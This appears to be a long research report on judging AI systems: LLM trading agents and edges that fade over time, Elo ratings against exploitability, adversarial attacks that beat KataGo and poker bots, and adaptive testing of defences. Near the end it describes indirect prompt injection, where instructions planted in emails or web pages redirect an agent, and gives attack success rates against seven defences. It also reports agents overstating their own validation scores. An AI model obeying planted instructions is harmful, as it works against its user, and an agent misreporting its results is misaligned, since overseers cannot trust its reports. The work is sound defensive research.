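Beating the market is harder than avoiding ruin, and it is less clear that better models help with it. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with three recent models, including Claude Fable 5. Each model's decisions fell short of the best achievable result by an average of 263 to 264 basis points, although Claude Fable 5 cost $204 to run and Qwen3.7-Plus cost $8. All three models received the same market summary, which may have contained nothing more that a better model could use. Trading tests on models from before the autumn of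 2026 also don't rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do better if they could choose their own data and methods, especially in small or new markets.

Published results leave out some of the agents most likely to be profitable. A fund whose agent earns steady alpha has good reason to keep it secret, since rivals who learn of it will copy it. The public record therefore describes agents that outsiders can build and are willing to discuss. A firm with private data and fast connections to the exchanges could be profiting from language models without appearing in any of these studies. But a fund's silence is not evidence that its agent makes money, because a fund whose agent failed would have just as little to announce.

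### Markets that had already adapted

All of these agents traded at prices that other people had already corrected. GPT-5.6 Luna may interpret an earnings report as well as a good analyst and still earn nothing from it, because faster traders acted on the same information and moved the price before the next open. The zero alpha measures the agent's skill relative to those traders. The same decisions might have earned a great deal in a market where nobody else could read the news.

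The tests provide almost no evidence of how the market would respond to the agents. In a backtest it cannot respond, because the prices are already recorded. KellyBench's odds were also fixed, and most accounts in the second fleet sent no orders to a real exchange. Even with real money, a $10,000 account is usually too small to affect prices noticeably. In the earlier example, where $1 million of buying moves the price by 1 basis point, $10,000 of buying would move it by a hundredth of a basis point. If one of these tests had found a large alpha, it would have estimated what a single small newcomer could earn, not what would remain once thousands of people ran the same agent.

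The memecoin fleet may be an exception. Its agents all used the same model and chose among the same twelve tokens, and on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak they placed 441 orders a minute. The market was so small that early orders probably raised the price for later ones. Of the 908 accounts that bought on the token's first day, 82 still held it when Barton and colleagues measured the results, and 89% of those were losing money. Those 82 are not a representative sample, because they exclude agents that had already sold at a profit, and the study does not separate the agents' effect on the price from everyone else's. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two portfolios (the tokens they shared divided by all the tokens either held) also rose from 30% to 47%.

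## How can a test measure an edge that is fading?

When a trading record is too short to separate skill from luck, the usual remedy is to wait for more data, which works if the edge is constant. If the edge is fading, each extra month of data comes from a weaker strategy than the month before.

### The race between evidence and decay

If a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of *S* and its returns are independent from one period to the next, its expected *t*-statistic after *T* years is *S*√*T*. A strategy with *S* = 1 therefore needs four years to reach, on average, a *t*-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for significance.

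Now let the Sharpe ratio decay exponentially, so that after *T* years it has fallen to *S*e^(−*kT*). Its half-life is ln 2/*k*, and the expected *t*-statistic of the average return becomes

*S*(1 − e^(−*kT*))/(*k*√*T*)

The expected value rises at first, because a longer record averages out more noise, and then falls, because the later, weaker years dilute the earlier, stronger ones. It peaks at about 0.638*S*/√*k*. With *S* = 1 and a half-life of two years, it peaks at 1.08 after 3.6 years, so it never reaches 2.

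| Years of data | Sharpe ratio by then | *t* if the edge were constant | *t* of the plain average | *t* with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 2.45 | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 3.16 | 0.88 | 1.20 |

The last column is for an analyst who somehow knows the half-life and weights each return in proportion to the edge at the time, so early returns count more. Even then, the limit is *S*/√(2*k*), or 1.20.

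These are averages, and luck can carry a single record past 2. At the peak, that happens to about 18% of strategies like this one, compared with about 2% of worthless ones. A firm that insists on significance would therefore reject four out of five of these strategies, although all of them were real. To reach 2 on average, a strategy with a two-year half-life would have to start with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.85, and one that starts at 1 would need a half-life of almost seven years. (Bonacorsi's three-year limit for a signal that starts at 2 follows from the same arithmetic, with ideal weights and a stricter standard of proof.)

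The peak comes when the edge has fallen to 28% of its starting value, whatever *S* and *k* are. At that point the average edge over the whole record is exactly twice the current edge. So an investor who waits for the strongest evidence and then trusts the average will expect twice what the strategy now earns.

Estimating the half-life is even harder. In the example, the Sharpe ratio averages 0.72 over the first two years and 0.36 over the next two, but the difference has a standard error of 1. Showing the decline at the usual significance threshold would take about 31 independent strategies with the same half-life. McLean and Pontiff could measure a decline because they pooled 97 predictors.

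All of this assumes smooth decay, constant volatility and a test that starts on the first day of the edge. If the test starts later, less of the edge is left to measure.

### More evidence from each year

Several independent strategies provide more evidence than one. Four like the one above, traded together, would have an expected *t*-statistic of 2.17 after 3.6 years. But if the returns of *N* strategies have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide only as much evidence as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand strategies provide less evidence than five independent ones.

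Copies of one AI agent provide few independent bets. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, studied agents on a platform run by their company, Everesteer. The agents build forecasting models from disguised futures data and stake virtual money on them. In one experiment, the daily results of agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.81, so eight of them provided about as much information as 1.2 independent agents.

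Mixing models from different developers may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value. The remainders were still correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Having the same developer made no significant difference to the correlation. Averaging over any number of such models would reduce the variance of the remainder by at most about half.

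Running one agent with many random seeds removes a different kind of noise, the variation in the agent's own behaviour. This variation is large. On seven of the ten prompts in Bencsik and colleagues' first set of experiments, the choice of language model explained less than half of the differences between runs. But every run uses the same market history, so even a thousand seeds can't show whether that history happened to suit the agent.

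Wang compared each decision 1,000 times with random alternatives from the same sector, which also removes some of the market's noise. If technology shares jump one day, the real choice and most of the random ones gain together, so the comparison cancels the jump.

### Splitting the data by time

Agents that build their own forecasting models usually hold back part of the data to check the models. If they choose the held-back days at random, the check can be worthless. On Everesteer's platform, the models predict how each instrument will rank by its return over 20 trading days. The outcomes for a Monday and the next day share 19 of their 20 days, and the input data hardly change overnight. A model trained on Monday can therefore do well on Tuesday by matching Tuesday's inputs to Monday's and repeating Monday's answer.

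Bencsik and colleagues compared the score each agent reported from its own check with its model's score on later data. The score is a rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, and was typically around 0.11 on the later data. In 26 of the 28 runs that held back random days, the agent overstated its score by more than 0.2. In the 115 runs that kept the days in time order, the median reported score was 0.009 below the later score, though three runs of the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still produced large overstatements. When the prompt included an instruction to leave a gap between training and checking days, no reported score was more than 0.049 too high.

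Several agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 noticed the leak and avoided it. But when the prompt left the method open, Sonnet 5.5 held out random days for testing in about half of its runs. A buyer who compared these models by the scores they reported would therefore have favoured the ones that checked their work badly.

A single year can be unrepresentative even when a test keeps the days in order. Before the four years that counted, the platform scored every model on a practice year, in which the patterns from the training data happened to run backwards. In the first set of experiments, 96% of valid runs had a negative score in the practice year, yet 98% had positive scores in all four later years. On the staking platform, eight agents mistook the bad practice year for the end of an edge and reversed their predictions. They lost 24 of 25 reversed stakes, whereas agents lost only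 16 of 714 other stakes. The experiments cover only one market history, so they can't show how often agents would make this mistake.

Another precaution is to fix the analysis in advance and test only on data from after the model's release. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) did both for forecasting models on US stock-index futures. This rules out memory of the test period and makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis. However, a model released six months ago has only six months of such data, over which a strategy with a constant Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected *t*-statistic of 0.71.

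### Markets that respond during the test

None of these methods shows what happens when other traders adopt the strategy. A test of that needs a market whose prices react to trades, and researchers have begun to build simulated ones.

The simplest design measures a model's advantage as more competitors use it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides. Each player on the less crowded side wins a point, and each of the others loses one. Of the 11 players, some ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

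A single Pro player earned 0.11 points a round more than the average Flash-Lite player. With two or three Pro players the advantage was gone, and with six they earned 0.33 points a round less. By interpolation, the advantage disappeared when about 13% of the players were Pro.

The six Pro players could have done better by splitting up. Chong and colleagues calculated that with perfect coordination they would have led by 0.36. But they tended to make the same choice, and six players out of 11 who choose alike are always the majority. The evidence for the initial advantage of 0.11 is weak, since its standard error is 0.13 and the experiment had at most three runs per setting. The game is also harsher than most markets, where a latecomer to a good trade usually earns less but doesn't automatically lose.

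Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, varied traders' capital as well as their number. Each simulated market has one of ten US stocks, a large investor whose demand they estimated from real holdings between 1982 and 2021, and one, two or five AI traders. The AI traders use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn more. Each period, they choose how much of their money to put into the stock. Buying 1% of its shares raises the price by about 2.7%. For comparison, Gufler and colleagues calculated the returns of traders who know exactly how the market works.

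Average returns per period, in percent, were as follows:

| Traders' combined capital, as a share of the stock's value | One AI trader | Two AI traders | Five AI traders | One fully informed trader | Five fully informed traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

A backtest is most like the first row, where one trader too small to move the price much earned 3.7% a period. Five AI traders with ten times as much capital between them lost 1.8% a period, which is 5.5 points worse. About 3.5 points of that drop would have happened even to fully informed traders, because traders were putting more money into the same predictable returns.

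The other two points came from the AI traders' learning. The traders experiment while they train, and each one's experiments add noise to the prices the others learn from. An AI trader that had trained alongside fully informed traders later earned up to 2.8% more than one that had trained alongside other learners. Gufler and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the problem, since real funds do much of their training on past data. The number of traders also doesn't fully explain the results. Two AI traders did better than one at the higher levels of capital, probably because each mistake costs a lone trader more when it has that much money.

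Ross and colleagues measured how much edge remained in a market for a single share as language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They increased the proportion of agents in steps from zero to 100%. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and every agent received a noisy signal of it. As the proportion of agents rose, the average gap between price and value shrank, reaching between 1.3 and 2.1 when agents made up the whole market. That gap is the edge that remains for the next trader who can estimate the value.

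The result reversed when all the agents read commentary that wrongly described the signal as 25% to 30% too high. The gap then grew as the agents' share rose, and reached five to seven times the size it had in a market of random traders. A newcomer who ignored the commentary would presumably have found more to exploit as adoption rose.

Some strategies can become more profitable as others copy them. Mizuta and Yagi (2026), in *Is an investor stolen their profits by mimic investors?*, added up to 99 copies of one strategy to a simulated exchange with 1,000 ordinary traders. When the copies bought below the true value and sold above it, their trades moved the price toward that value, and the average profit per copy fell. But when the copies followed trends, each purchase pushed the price further in the same direction, and the average profit rose. The ordinary traders never learn to bet against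 the trend followers, so the simulation doesn't show how long such profits would last.

In these three markets, the researchers decided how many traders would use each strategy. In *CrashGym* (2026), the choice of strategy depends on profit. After a simulated crash, one participant chooses at random between buying undervalued shares and following a fixed selling pattern. At each step, the simulator tries both strategies on copies of the exchange and shifts the odds towards whichever earned more. If both are equally likely and one earns 100 units more, the probability of choosing it rises to 52.4%. A test like this can measure how an agent's own trades change the strategies it will face next.

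### How well do simulated traders stand in for real ones?

Language models are an unreliable substitute for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which human buyers and sellers quickly settle near the price that balances supply and demand. The language-model traders never fully settled there, and their prices varied more than people's in every round. The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) behaved more like people. They predicted that recent price moves would continue and produced bubbles, as people do in such experiments. But they acted on their forecasts much more consistently than people do, so a simulated crowd might react faster than a real one.

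This matters less when the question is how language-model agents affect each other, since the simulation can use the same models that would trade in practice. The simulations are weaker at representing other traders. Ross and colleagues filled the rest of the market with random traders, and the large investor in Gufler and colleagues' market never changes its demand in response to the AI traders. Real funds would adapt, which could shrink the edge faster or create new edges.

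*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses and notes that nobody has studied the market impact of many such agents at scale. The simulations are good evidence that a score can depend heavily on adoption and capital, and they can identify conditions that reverse the usual decline. They can't be used to estimate a half-life in months, because their rounds aren't calibrated to the time real traders need to discover, test and fund a strategy.

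A precise figure can therefore be misleading. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, give the half-life of a signal as ln 2/(*θ* + *δ*), where *θ* is its natural rate of decay and *δ* is the extra decay from AI traders, which grows with adoption. Their model implies a half-life of 18 months at current adoption, down from five to seven years before AI. But the 18 months depends on the values they chose for adoption and how similar AI systems are, and they checked the model against simulated funds. They also based *θ* on the decline of published anomalies, which already includes other traders' responses. The formula is still useful for separating drift from response.

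### What a report should state

A single Sharpe ratio leaves out most of what a buyer needs. A better report would give the ratio at several levels of capital and with different numbers of competitors using the same strategy, much as the earlier table does for traders sharing one mispriced share. It should also state whether each figure comes from live trading, a simulation or a formula.

A test also needs to specify the rules for filling orders. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) changed only those rules and kept the agents, prices and performance measure the same. The agents' ranking often changed in a small market with two assets, but was more stable with more assets.

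An average over a fading record overstates the current edge, so the report should show results separately for successive periods, mark when outsiders could first have learned of the method, and estimate the edge's half-life with an interval. That interval can be wide. For the falling Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 headline strategy, an exponential curve fitted to four figures from late 2021 to early 2024, with more weight on the longer periods, gives a half-life of about one year, with a 95% interval from roughly five months to eight years.

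An interval that wide is still worth publishing, because a buyer can use it to decide how soon to test again. If the half-life might be five months, a two-year-old score provides almost no information about the current edge.

Adoption counts only the traders who use the same strategy. An opponent who studies the strategy to beat it can do more damage than a trader who copies it. Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent would win against the strategy, beyond the value of the game.

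## What does a rating against opponents tell us?

Researchers usually report a game-playing AI's average performance against many opponents, most often as an Elo rating. Exploitability measures how the AI would do against the best possible opponent. A player can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. The clearest evidence comes from Go and poker, where researchers built opponents specifically to beat strong programs.

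### Skill as a single number

Arpad Elo designed his system for chess. Each player *i* has a rating *r*ᵢ, and the predicted chance that *i* beats *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning, or odds of about 3.2 to 1. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, or 10 to 1. After each game, the winner gains a constant (usually 16 or 32) multiplied by their predicted chance of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. With a constant of 32, a player with a 76% chance of winning gains 8 points by winning and drops 24 by losing.

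The prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, so the formula assumes that all players lie on one line from weakest to strongest. It also implies that if Ann's odds of beating Bob are 3.2 to 1, and Bob's odds of beating Carol are the same, then Ann's odds of beating Carol are the product, about 10 to 1. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the odds multiply like this for every three players.

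Ratings can't predict who wins at rock, paper, scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other. All three get the same rating, so the rating formula gives each player a 50% chance in games whose results are certain. Game theorists call a game with cycles like this one non-transitive.

Cycles also occur among strong programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program, Zen. The version that relied on its value network (which estimates who is winning) won 70% of its games against the version that relied on its policy network (which suggests moves). The policy version won every game against Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in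 two of these three pairings.

### How the pool changes the ratings

Suppose a second scissors player joins the tournament and everyone plays everyone else. Rock now beats two opponents and loses to one, so its average score rises from 0 to +0.33 a game, while paper's falls to −0.33. These averages change even though no player has become better or worse at the game. Elo ratings fitted to the results would put rock about 180 points above paper and give it a 74% chance of winning their match, even though rock always loses to paper.

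Copies of a player can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player A who beats B in 55% of games and C in 90%, while B beats C in 52%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo gives A only a 63% chance against C, because most of the games involve B.

The same problem affects current tests of language models. In Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind, ten models released by February 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player poker. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ranked them by average winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Grok 4 came third, with 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its average came from large wins over a few opponents, such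 as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of their matches. Grok 4 might well have ranked lower in a pool without GPT-5 mini.

### Average and worst case

Even a fair average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose most players in a rock, paper, scissors league choose scissors 80% of the time, and choose rock and paper 10% of the time each. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

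| Strategy | Average per game in this league | Average against the best possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.7 | −1 |
| Always scissors | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | −0.7 | −1 |
| Choose at random, one third each | 0 | 0 |

Always playing rock wins 80% of games and loses 10%, which makes it the best strategy in the league. But an opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every game. Random play wins only as often as it loses in the league, but nobody can beat it on average.

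A best response to a strategy is whichever strategy earns the most against it. If *u*(*t*, *s*) is what strategy *t* earns on average against *s*, the exploitability of *s* is

max over all *t* of *u*(*t*, *s*), minus *v*

where *v* is the value of the game, or what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly. Here *v* is 0, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 and random play has an exploitability of 0. If each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't be exploited.

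Ideally, a player has a high average score and low exploitability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both for 43 programs from old tournaments, using matches of 1,000 rounds. The best program, Greenberg, won by an average of 288 points, and no program in the pool beat it by an average of more than 4. Greenberg predicts its opponent's next choice in several ways and uses whichever has worked best so far, so it can exploit an opponent's habits without forming obvious ones of its own.

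That combination is hard to achieve. The same study tested four learning algorithms with different amounts of memory. When they could use the last two rounds, their average winnings rose from about 60 points to 174, but the most that any of the 43 programs could win from them also rose, from about 28 points to 130. A test that reported only average winnings would have shown a clear improvement and missed the second increase.

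### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to stop copies and weak opponents from distorting an average. Imagine that two people each name a player from the pool, and the named players then compete. Either person can choose at random, with any probabilities they like. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the logarithm of the odds that player *i* beats player *j*. An equilibrium of this naming game is a set of probabilities *p* that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. Player *i*'s score is then its average against an opponent drawn with those probabilities:

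*n*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ

Among rock, paper and scissors, each gets a probability of one third and a score of 0. If a second scissors player joins, the two scissors players get one sixth each and every score stays at 0. If one player beats all the others, it gets all the probability, and everyone else's score depends only on how they do against that player. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, justify this weighting by noting that a plain average treats every opponent as equally likely, but people who can choose a strategy tend to use their strongest ones.

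Nash averaging can be unstable, and its results still depend on who is in the pool. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change in win rates shifts the weights from one half each for two players to everything for one of them. The method can also weight tasks, and in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight programs that had played 54 Atari games. It put all the task weight on four games, and four programs tied for first. When they added human scores and a program that acted at random, the human replaced one of the four tied programs, and only one of the original four games kept any weight.

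No reweighting can account for an opponent that nobody has entered. For several years, this was the situation of the best Go programs.

### An amateur-level opponent beats KataGo

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and in 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In theory, an idealised version of self-play training leads to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. To test how close KataGo had come to this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal parameters. In the games, it could only place stones or pass.

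Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

Another adversary, trained against the patched version with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

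KataGo's search before each move is measured in visits, roughly the number of future positions it examines. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs, so the adversary, KataGo and the amateurs form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. If a pool contained only KataGo, one of those amateurs and the adversary, Nash averaging would give all three the same score. That would be a fair warning about KataGo's weakness, but an absurd description of how well each plays Go.

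People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

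### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

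In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual convolutional network might judge groups of stones too locally to understand a large ring.

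The table shows how newly trained adversaries did. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
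| Nine rounds of training | Ring attack, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Ring attack, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against existing attacks. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to the original adversary, and during the nine rounds each new defender, given a modest amount of search, usually beat every earlier adversary. A static test using those attacks would therefore have made the problem look nearly solved. But every defence failed the adaptive test, in which the attacker trains against the finished defence. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, took only 6% of the compute used to train its victim, and the separately trained adversary in the table took less than 5%.

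The defences still helped, since they made attacks take more compute and often made them less reliable when the defender searched more. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. They suggest that faster ways to find attacks might eventually let a defender train on enough of them.

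In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why that could take a long time. Rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. They also come in an enormous number of varieties, differing in the size of the ring, the space inside it and the groups around it. Each adversary learns only one or two that work, so a patch for those leaves many others open.

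No one seems to have since published a defence of KataGo that withstands new adversaries. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cited these attacks as ways to exploit the program, which it called a current state-of-the-art system.

### Poker programs that would do better to fold

In poker, exploitability can be measured in chips lost. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured it for programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all designed to approximate an equilibrium. In their 2016 matches with each other, the top three programs differed by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand.

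Lisý and Bowling built an opponent that could look up how each program would play any hand. The opponent starts with all 1,326 two-card hands as possibilities and removes those that include its own cards. After every bet, it multiplies the probability of each remaining hand by the chance that the program would have bet that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming for simplicity that nobody will bet again.

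Every program tested lost at least 3.18 big blinds a hand to this opponent, more than 130 times the gap between the top three. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The programs lost so much mainly because they treated similar hands as identical to keep their calculations manageable. The competition's winner was not tested, but Slumbot, which came second, and Act1, which came third, both were. Slumbot lost about 4.0 big blinds a hand and Act1 lost 3.3, so Act1 was harder to exploit.

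Playing against a single strong opponent doesn't solve this. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets developers test poker agents against a proprietary program that has outperformed Slumbot. This is a demanding test of general strength, but a strong opponent may never look for the particular mistake that would ruin an agent. Even a perfect opponent may fail to expose it. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy of playing at random.

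### Why nobody knows the true figure

Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, and researchers can calculate it exactly only in fairly small games. No-limit poker can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. In games that large, researchers usually build the strongest attacker they can and measure how much it wins. The best possible opponent would do at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability.

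A lower bound is strong evidence only when the attack succeeds. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a program that treated every hand separately but considered only a few bet sizes. An opponent limited to the same bet sizes lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, though a full search for the best response within those limits won 0.09. When the opponent could choose from 56 bet sizes, it won 2.4 against the same program.

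The same warning applies to the Go results. The final-round adversary won 42% of its games against the defender with 16 times as much search, while the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% as the same defender searched more. Anyone who had tried only the separately trained adversary might have concluded that search fixes the problem. In rock, paper, scissors, where attacks are easy to study, the best attacker among the 43 tournament programs achieved on average only 75% of what specially trained attackers did.

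A low figure for exploitability therefore means little unless the researchers also report how hard they searched for an attack. Tseng and colleagues report the attacker's compute as a share of the defender's, along with the win rate at each level of search. A buyer can use those figures to estimate how much compute an attack would take, even though the true maximum exploitability is unknown.

### When the average is what matters

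Developers could reply that hardly anyone will train a program to beat theirs, so a rating should describe the opponents it will actually meet. In the scissors league, this is a good argument. If a fraction *a* of games are against people who have learned to answer rock with paper, always playing rock earns

0.7(1 − *a*) − *a*

a game. This beats random play as long as *a* is below about 41%. A player who insisted on being unexploitable would give up 0.7 points a game to guard against opponents who might never appear.

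The fraction is likely to stay low if opponents gain little by winning, or can't study the strategy before they play. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games is barely affected by the ring attack. The poker programs were reasonably safe in the competition because their rivals couldn't check how they would play every hand, as Lisý and Bowling's opponent could. Changing the strategy continually, as Greenberg's does, also helps because it gives an attacker no fixed target.

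But the fraction can rise suddenly, so a past record is a poor guide to it. For KataGo, it was close to zero for three years. Then one group carried out the search and published a method that any reader could use without a computer. Since then, other people have used ring attacks to beat several top Go programs. The average is therefore least reliable for a fixed program that anyone can query and that people can make money by beating. Much deployed software fits this description.

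## How can safety and security be measured when attackers adapt?

Attackers can probe a deployed defence for as long as they like before choosing an attack. A static test reverses this order, because researchers fix the attacks in advance and the developer can keep adjusting the defence until it stops them. An adaptive test, like those the Go programs failed, lets the attacker choose attacks after the defence is fixed.

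The order can change which defence looks best. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to use a filter that recognises attacks A and B or a rule that limits what the software may do.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Static test with A and B | Attacker who knows all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Rule | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The filter does better on the static test, but it is the worse choice against anyone who finds C. Running the test on more cases would only make the 0% estimate more precise.

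### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned how much it matters that attackers adapt from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. By 2018 many papers had proposed defences, but their tests often relied on attack programs that were older than the defence.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine of these defences, all from one leading conference. Their developers had reported robustness even against attackers who knew everything about the classifier. Seven relied on an effect that made the classifier's errors harder for the usual attack programs to find but did not remove them. When Athalye and colleagues adapted the tests to each defence, six of the seven failed completely and the other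 failed in part. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, withstood their tests.

Developers then began to run adaptive tests on their own defences, with mixed success. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although their developers had generally tried to test them adaptively.

Standard practice changed too. In a 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues asked developers to state what the attacker knows and may change, to design attacks for the particular defence, and to release their code. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They tested more than 50 published classifiers with it, and all but one were less robust than their developers had reported. But AutoAttack is a static test, so a developer can build a defence that happens to pass it.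 RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore starts with AutoAttack but also accepts results from stronger attacks that outsiders design for a particular classifier.

### Planted instructions

AI agents have brought the problem back. An attacker can plant instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads, to make it do something its user never asked for. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Some mark the retrieved text or surround it with reminders, some filter it, some run hidden checks on the agent, and one retrains the model.

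The table gives the success rate of the best attack on each defence, in percent, for agents running the small model Qwen3-4B.

| | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting (marks) | 45.7 | 52.5 |
| DataSentinel (hidden check) | 33.6 | 50.0 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Sandwiching (reminders) | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 6.0 | 30.0 |
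| PIGuard (filter) | 5.7 | 50.0 |
| MetaSecAlign (retraining) | 4.5 | 25.0 |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7 | 41.8 |

On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 points instead of 20.1.

These averages exaggerate the effect of adaptation. The static rates cover 420 cases, but the adaptive rates cover 40, which He and colleagues chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The rate also rose by 11.3 points with no defence, so perhaps half of the average gap on Qwen3-4B has little to do with the defences.

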